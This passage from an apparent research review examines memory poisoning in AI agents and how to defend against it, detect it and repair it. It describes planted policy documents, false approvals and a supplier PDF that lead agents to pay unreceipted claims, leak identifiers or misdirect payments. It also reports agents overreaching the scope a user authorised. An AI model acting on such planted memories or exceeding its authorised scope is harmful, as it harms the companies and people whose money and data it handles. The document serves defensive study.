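An agent could store each memory with its scope, for instance "receipts waived for the Lima team, hotels only, until 30 June, approved by the team's manager". Ordinary code would compare each new expense claim with those limits. If the claim fell outside them, the agent could use the memory in its answer but not to authorise payment. The agent would also ask the user before relying on a remembered preference to do anything irreversible.

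The code and the question to the user catch different errors. Of the earlier 100 claims, 70 had a receipt filed elsewhere and 30 had none. If the stored note keeps its condition, the code passes the 70 and stops the 30, even if the agent would have misread the note. If the agent has shortened the note to "no receipt needed", the code passes all 100 claims because they all fall within the note's scope. Only the question to the user could then prevent the 30 wrong payments.

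But payments are hard to reverse, so the expense agent would ask about all 100 claims, and the company might as well do without it. With a limit on the amount, the agent could pay small claims by itself and ask only about large ones, such as large hotel bills. The agent could instead ask once, when it first writes the rule to memory, but a manager could easily approve "no receipt needed" without thinking of the cases it shouldn't cover.

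Nobody seems to have tested this whole arrangement. Motwani's system and *PerMIT* deal with values from outside, not with a trusted user's preference that has grown too broad. Cerruti and colleagues tested records with separate fields for scope. When models updated those records session by session, unauthorised actions averaged 27.7%, compared with 14.9% for free text, so adding the fields doesn't ensure that the model fills them in correctly. Results with corrected records were near-perfect, which suggests that an accurate scope would be worth having. However, some agents in Liang and colleagues' experiments overreached even with the full transcript, so ordinary code should make the comparison.

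### Limits per source and voting

An agent that learns from past cases could also limit how many of them come from one person. Suppose it retrieves four cases, of which three are false approvals planted by a colleague and one is genuine. In the earlier Bayesian example, the false rule started at odds of 1 to 10 and each case changed the odds by a factor of 3, so these four cases would give the rule a probability of 47%. If the agent retrieved only one case per person and the other three were genuine, the probability would be about 1%. An attacker with several accounts could get around the limit.

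Voting offers a firmer guarantee. The agent divides its cases into separate groups, makes a decision from each group alone and takes the most common answer. One poisoned case can change at most one group's vote, which narrows the winner's lead by at most two. If the winning answer has v₁ votes and the next has v₂, then p poisoned cases cannot have decided the result as long as

2p < v₁ − v₂

If 15 cases are split into five groups and the vote is five to none for requiring a receipt, two poisoned cases could not have changed the outcome, but three could. If the agent puts all of one person's cases in the same group, p is the number of dishonest people instead of the number of false cases, so an attacker gains nothing by planting more cases under the same name.

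The guarantee requires the system to assign each case to a group independently of the others, so that a planted case cannot push genuine ones out of several groups, as it might in an ordinary memory search. The method also takes several model calls per decision and gives the model fewer examples to learn from in each one. It does not protect against true cases that mislead. If five employees on the same trip each have an approval whose receipt was filed elsewhere, every group could vote for the wrong rule even with no poisoned cases. Neither voting nor limiting cases per source seems to have been tested on agents' stored cases.

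*PerMIT* has a related guarantee for memories that many users share. An entry becomes available without further checks once N different users or agents have approved it. If an attacker controls f of them, at least N − f honest reviewers must miss the poison. If each catches it with probability q or better, the chance that they all miss it is at most

(1 − q)^(N − f)

With q at 0.6, N at 10 and f at 4, this is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. The full bound adds a second term for poison that a reviewer rejects but a panel later reinstates. Raising N does not reduce that term. In the researchers' illustrative setting, the total is at most 0.9%. That limit applies to each attempt, so an attacker who submits many entries is more likely to get at least one through.

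The bound depends on a cap on the number of identities the attacker controls and on a minimum catch rate among the least careful reviewers. Shared blind spots raise the risk, which is a concern if the reviewers all run on the same model. The bound held in five billion simulated attempts, but the researchers had set the reviewers' accuracy themselves. In a smaller test with real models as reviewers, none of 12 planted entries received enough approvals.

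## Finding and removing poison after it has been stored

No defence keeps out every false memory, so a company also needs a way to remove the ones that get through. Suppose the expense company discovers in June that its agent has been paying field-travel claims without receipts since March, when it stored a false exemption from a hotel's email. Someone deletes that memory, but the payments continue because other records the agent has made since then still carry the false rule. The agent has merged the exemption into a note about deadlines, saved dozens of approvals as past cases and written a skill for field-travel claims.

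Ordinary memory systems do little about such leftovers. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied six of them, including Mem0 and A-MEM, with no attacker involved. After someone deleted or corrected a source, or a software change made it obsolete, between 70% and 94% of the affected items stayed available to the agent, and at least 92% of its later actions used the outdated information. Lin and colleagues add that a summary or plan the agent is currently using can also remain after the record is deleted.

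### The steps of a repair

A full repair has five steps:

1. Notice the behaviour. An auditor at the expense company finds payments without receipts.
2. Trace it to a memory, after checking that a memory is the cause at all.
3. Find everything the agent derived from that memory, such as the merged note, the approvals and the skill.
4. Remove these items, or return the whole store to an earlier state.
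5. Test again, using the claims that went wrong and others that the agent should handle as before.

Zhao and colleagues propose a safe order for the fourth step. The system first withdraws every affected item, so the agent can't use a bad summary during the repair. It then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid, checks the results and puts them back into use. If the provenance records are complete, no outdated item remains available, but in their tests the system restored only 5% to 45% of the derived items it might have rebuilt.

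*MemTX* (2026) also tracks derived records, but when an action is irreversible, such as a settled refund, it can only log the action.

### Is it the memory or the model?

To separate a memory fault from a model fault, an investigator can run the same task with and without the suspect memory. The model, instructions, claim and tool results stay the same, and a simulated payment system replaces the real one. Models vary from run to run, so each version needs repeating. If p₁ is the rate of misconduct with the memory and p₀ the rate without it, then

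effect of the memory = p₁ − p₀

With invented figures for the expense agent:

| Wrong approvals with the memory | Without it | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | The memory |
| 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | The model, its instructions or another memory |
| 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | The memory and something else |

In the second case, the investigator can rerun the task with an empty store. If the agent still approves the claims, the problem is in the model or its instructions.

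Removing a memory also shortens the prompt, so a careful test also tries replacing the memory with a harmless one. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, ran this test on an assistant that had drawn conclusions from false facts. After they corrected the facts, the assistant answered 90.7% of questions correctly with an outdated conclusion still in memory and 99.6% with it removed. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the conclusion's content had caused the errors.

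The two causes can overlap, because a memory that misleads one model may not affect another. For example, notes about skipping confirmation misled Sonnet 4.6 far more often than Fable 5. Switching to a better model might therefore stop the wrong payments, but the false memory would remain in the store, where other agents could still read it.

### Semantic Norm Drift

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue that companies will blame the model and retrain it while the poison stays in memory. In their attack, Semantic Norm Drift, someone uploads one document, written like a compliance policy, to a store shared by three agents. The store doesn't record where the document came from, so in later sessions the agents treat it as company policy and include customer or patient identifiers in reports that shouldn't contain them.

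Two safety classifiers, one of them trained to detect memory poisoning, flagged none of the 70 documents tested. In 59 of the 65 cases that met the researchers' criteria for a valid attack, the main agent model's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. The researchers also ran an automatic method for finding the cause of failures on 64 confirmed failures, and it attributed all of them to the model.

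They conclude from this result that standard investigations will misdiagnose such attacks, but the design supports a much narrower claim. They tried three methods, and only one attributed every case to the model. Another attributed 32 cases to the model and 32 to memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous.

The test also included no failures that the model had really caused. A method that always answered "the model" would have produced the same 64 out of 64, so the result can't show whether the tested method distinguishes the two causes. The researchers could have used five documents as controls, but they excluded them because the main model disclosed the identifiers just as often without those documents.

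Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that auditing the model can't separate the two causes. The proof holds only if the auditor ignores what the agent retrieved. Someone who read the retrieved text would find the planted policy, and the agent's reasoning usually referred directly to it.

The other evidence for the claim is also weak. The company that keeps retraining its model is an invented example. The paper describes 31 organisations as caught in this loop, but these are the companies Microsoft found planting memories to promote themselves.

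The amount of harm is also uncertain. A text search found the forbidden identifiers in 19% of outputs, while a model judge found them in 88%. The search may have missed some that appeared under other names, but the gap is too large to rest on a model's judgment alone. All the agents ran on small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The study does show that a plausible policy document can get past filters and mislead such agents, and that one automatic method can misdiagnose the result.

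Their own test for the cause is more useful. It removes memories one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, until the misconduct stops. After each removal, it reruns the task three times. It found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable attack cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases.

These figures come from the sixth run, after the researchers had increased the number of repeats and replaced a document. Two earlier runs each had a false alarm. With only 14 harmless cases, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. In the three missed cases, the model kept disclosing patient identifiers after the document was gone. Ahad and colleagues attribute this partly to clinical terms in the reports the model had accumulated.

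### Tracing harm with MemAudit

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, use the same kind of removal to rank suspicious memories after an attack. They give an output a harm score h of 1 if it does what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. The influence of a memory m on a harmful event is

influence(m) = h(original output) − h(output without m)

MemAudit adds up each memory's influence across all the harmful events. It also gives each memory an anomaly score, which is higher if the memory contradicts others on the same subject. It then ranks the memories, with a weight of 0.6 on influence and 0.4 on anomaly, and deletes those at the top.

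Tan and colleagues tested it on MINJA, the attack that works through ordinary queries. These are the attack success rates on questions or shopping tasks that the attacker had targeted:

| Task and model | Before | After random deletion | After MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 74% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 49% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83% | 87% | 0% |
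| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 82% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 78% | 0% |

Another table in the paper gives 0% instead of 10% for DeepSeek on questions. Using either score alone left success rates of 28% to 50%, so combining the two scores helped.

Tan and colleagues don't report how many of the deleted memories were poisoned or how many good ones were lost, so we can't tell how accurately MemAudit identifies poison. The method also depended heavily on the weights. Changing the weight on influence to 0.4 or 0.8 left attack success rates of 19% to 40%. Calculating the harm score required knowing the attacker's goal, such as the product the attacker wanted people to buy, but a real investigator might know only that something had gone wrong.

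Reruns take the most computation, because each harmful event needs one for every memory the agent retrieved. If an agent retrieves five memories at a time, investigating 100 events would take 500 reruns, and one shopping task can take 15 steps. Tan and colleagues don't report a measured total.

MemAudit stopped working when about a quarter of the store was poisoned, and attacks still succeeded 40% to 87% of the time after the audit. Suppose the expense agent retrieves three false approvals, any one of which is enough to get a claim paid. If one is removed, the claim is still paid, so each has an influence of zero. The poisoned memories are also consistent with one another, which makes them look less anomalous. An investigator could remove memories in groups instead, but the number of possible groups grows quickly, from 15 for four memories to more than a million for 20.

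### Following the poison into later records

After finding the source, the investigator has to decide which later records need to change, because some may still be correct. If the expense agent approved a claim because of the false exemption but the receipt was also on file, the approval is still right. In the experiments by Chae and colleagues, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong afterwards.

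An incomplete record of provenance can be enough for repair if it keeps the right links. Chae and colleagues had a model record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, the model recorded about half of the dependencies, yet a repair that followed these links reached at least 95% of the wrong conclusions. Following the same number of randomly chosen links reached about two thirds. However, these conclusions followed fixed yes-or-no rules, and an agent's notes rarely have such clear logic.

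### Removing poison without losing the rest

In *MEMSECBENCH*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed 310 planted rules through storage, use and repair. In one example, a supplier's PDF contains a payment instruction valid until 30 June. The agent stores it without the date and sends a July payment to an obsolete account.

They tested 24 combinations of agent platform, memory system and model. On average, the poison stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. For the repair, they asked the agent to compare its memory with the official documents in its workspace and correct only what was unsafe, without telling it which memory was bad. The average results for the poisoned cases were:

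| Result of the repair | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Poison gone, all required memories kept | 56.1% |
| Poison gone, some required memories lost | 30.2% |
| Poison still there, all required memories kept | 6.4% |
| Poison still there, some required memories lost | 7.3% |

A company that checked only whether the poison was gone would count 86.3% of these repairs as successful. Results also varied between set-ups. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, the agent fully repaired 93.3% of cases in OpenClaw but only 24.0% in Hermes.

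The researchers ran each case once, and their model judge agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. Each repair also started before the agent had acted on the poison, so there were no later decisions to correct. An agent that had followed a false rule for three months would probably be harder to repair.

Some poison can't be deleted without losing something useful. Deleting the expense agent's merged note, for example, would also delete the deadline. In *MEMSECBENCH* the agent could correct a memory, but *memorywire* (2026) reports that every automatic method short of wiping the store failed when a malicious instruction was part of a legitimate memory. *memorywire* sets such memories aside for a person to review. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes weakening poisoned memories instead of deleting them, but notes that this is difficult because they are closely connected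 with good ones.

### Rollback, deletion or expiry

Returning the store to an earlier state, deleting selected memories and letting memories expire each lose different things. Suppose the expense agent has 10,000 useful memories, of which it wrote 2,000 in the 90 days since the poison arrived:

| Method | Useful memories lost | Poison that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the day before the poison | 2,000 | None, if the date is right |
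| Delete suspicious memories, with 1% of good ones wrongly flagged | 100 | Anything the search missed |
| Expire everything older than 90 days | 8,000 | Every copy made since |

Selective deletion loses the least here, but only because the false-alarm rate in this invented example is low. Rollback is the safest choice if nobody can tell what the poison has affected. The company can then recover some of the 2,000 memories if it kept the original records of those sessions. Expiry is the worst repair because the copies are newer than the original. It suits memories that had an end date from the start, such as a waiver for one trip.

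Marking a memory as expired may not stop an agent from acting on it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, and none reliably enforced the change in every case. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the old one first, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of those trials. The agents received only the text of each policy, without the mark showing which one was invalid.

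### Testing again

A repair can correct the immediate error and still leave the agent likely to repeat it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested several repairs on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases with GPT-4o. Their own method deletes the faulty memory, follows recorded links to whatever depended on it, keeps anything with other support, and reruns only the steps that affect the answer. They then loaded the repaired memory into a fresh session and repeated the request. The third column combines the two results:

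| Repair | Correct at first | Correct both times | Good memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the whole memory | 41% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories the agent retrieved | 34% | 19% | 79% | 4.1 |
| Method modelled on MemAudit | 32% | 23% | 98% | 10.4 |
| A model decides what to redo | 77% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow links, rerun selected steps | 85% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
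| Follow links, rerun nearly everything | 84% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Resetting the memory did badly because it also erased good memories that many answers depended on. Following links and rerunning selected steps worked best at first, but letting a model decide what to redo worked slightly better when the request came again. Rerunning nearly everything gave the most lasting repairs but took about four times as many model calls as the selective version.

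All these methods were given the faulty memories, so the figures don't include the work of finding them. The cases also had little spread to clean up, because 141 of the 143 derived memories that the poison or other errors might have affected had other trusted support. At the expense company, by contrast, the approvals since March might have no support except the false rule.
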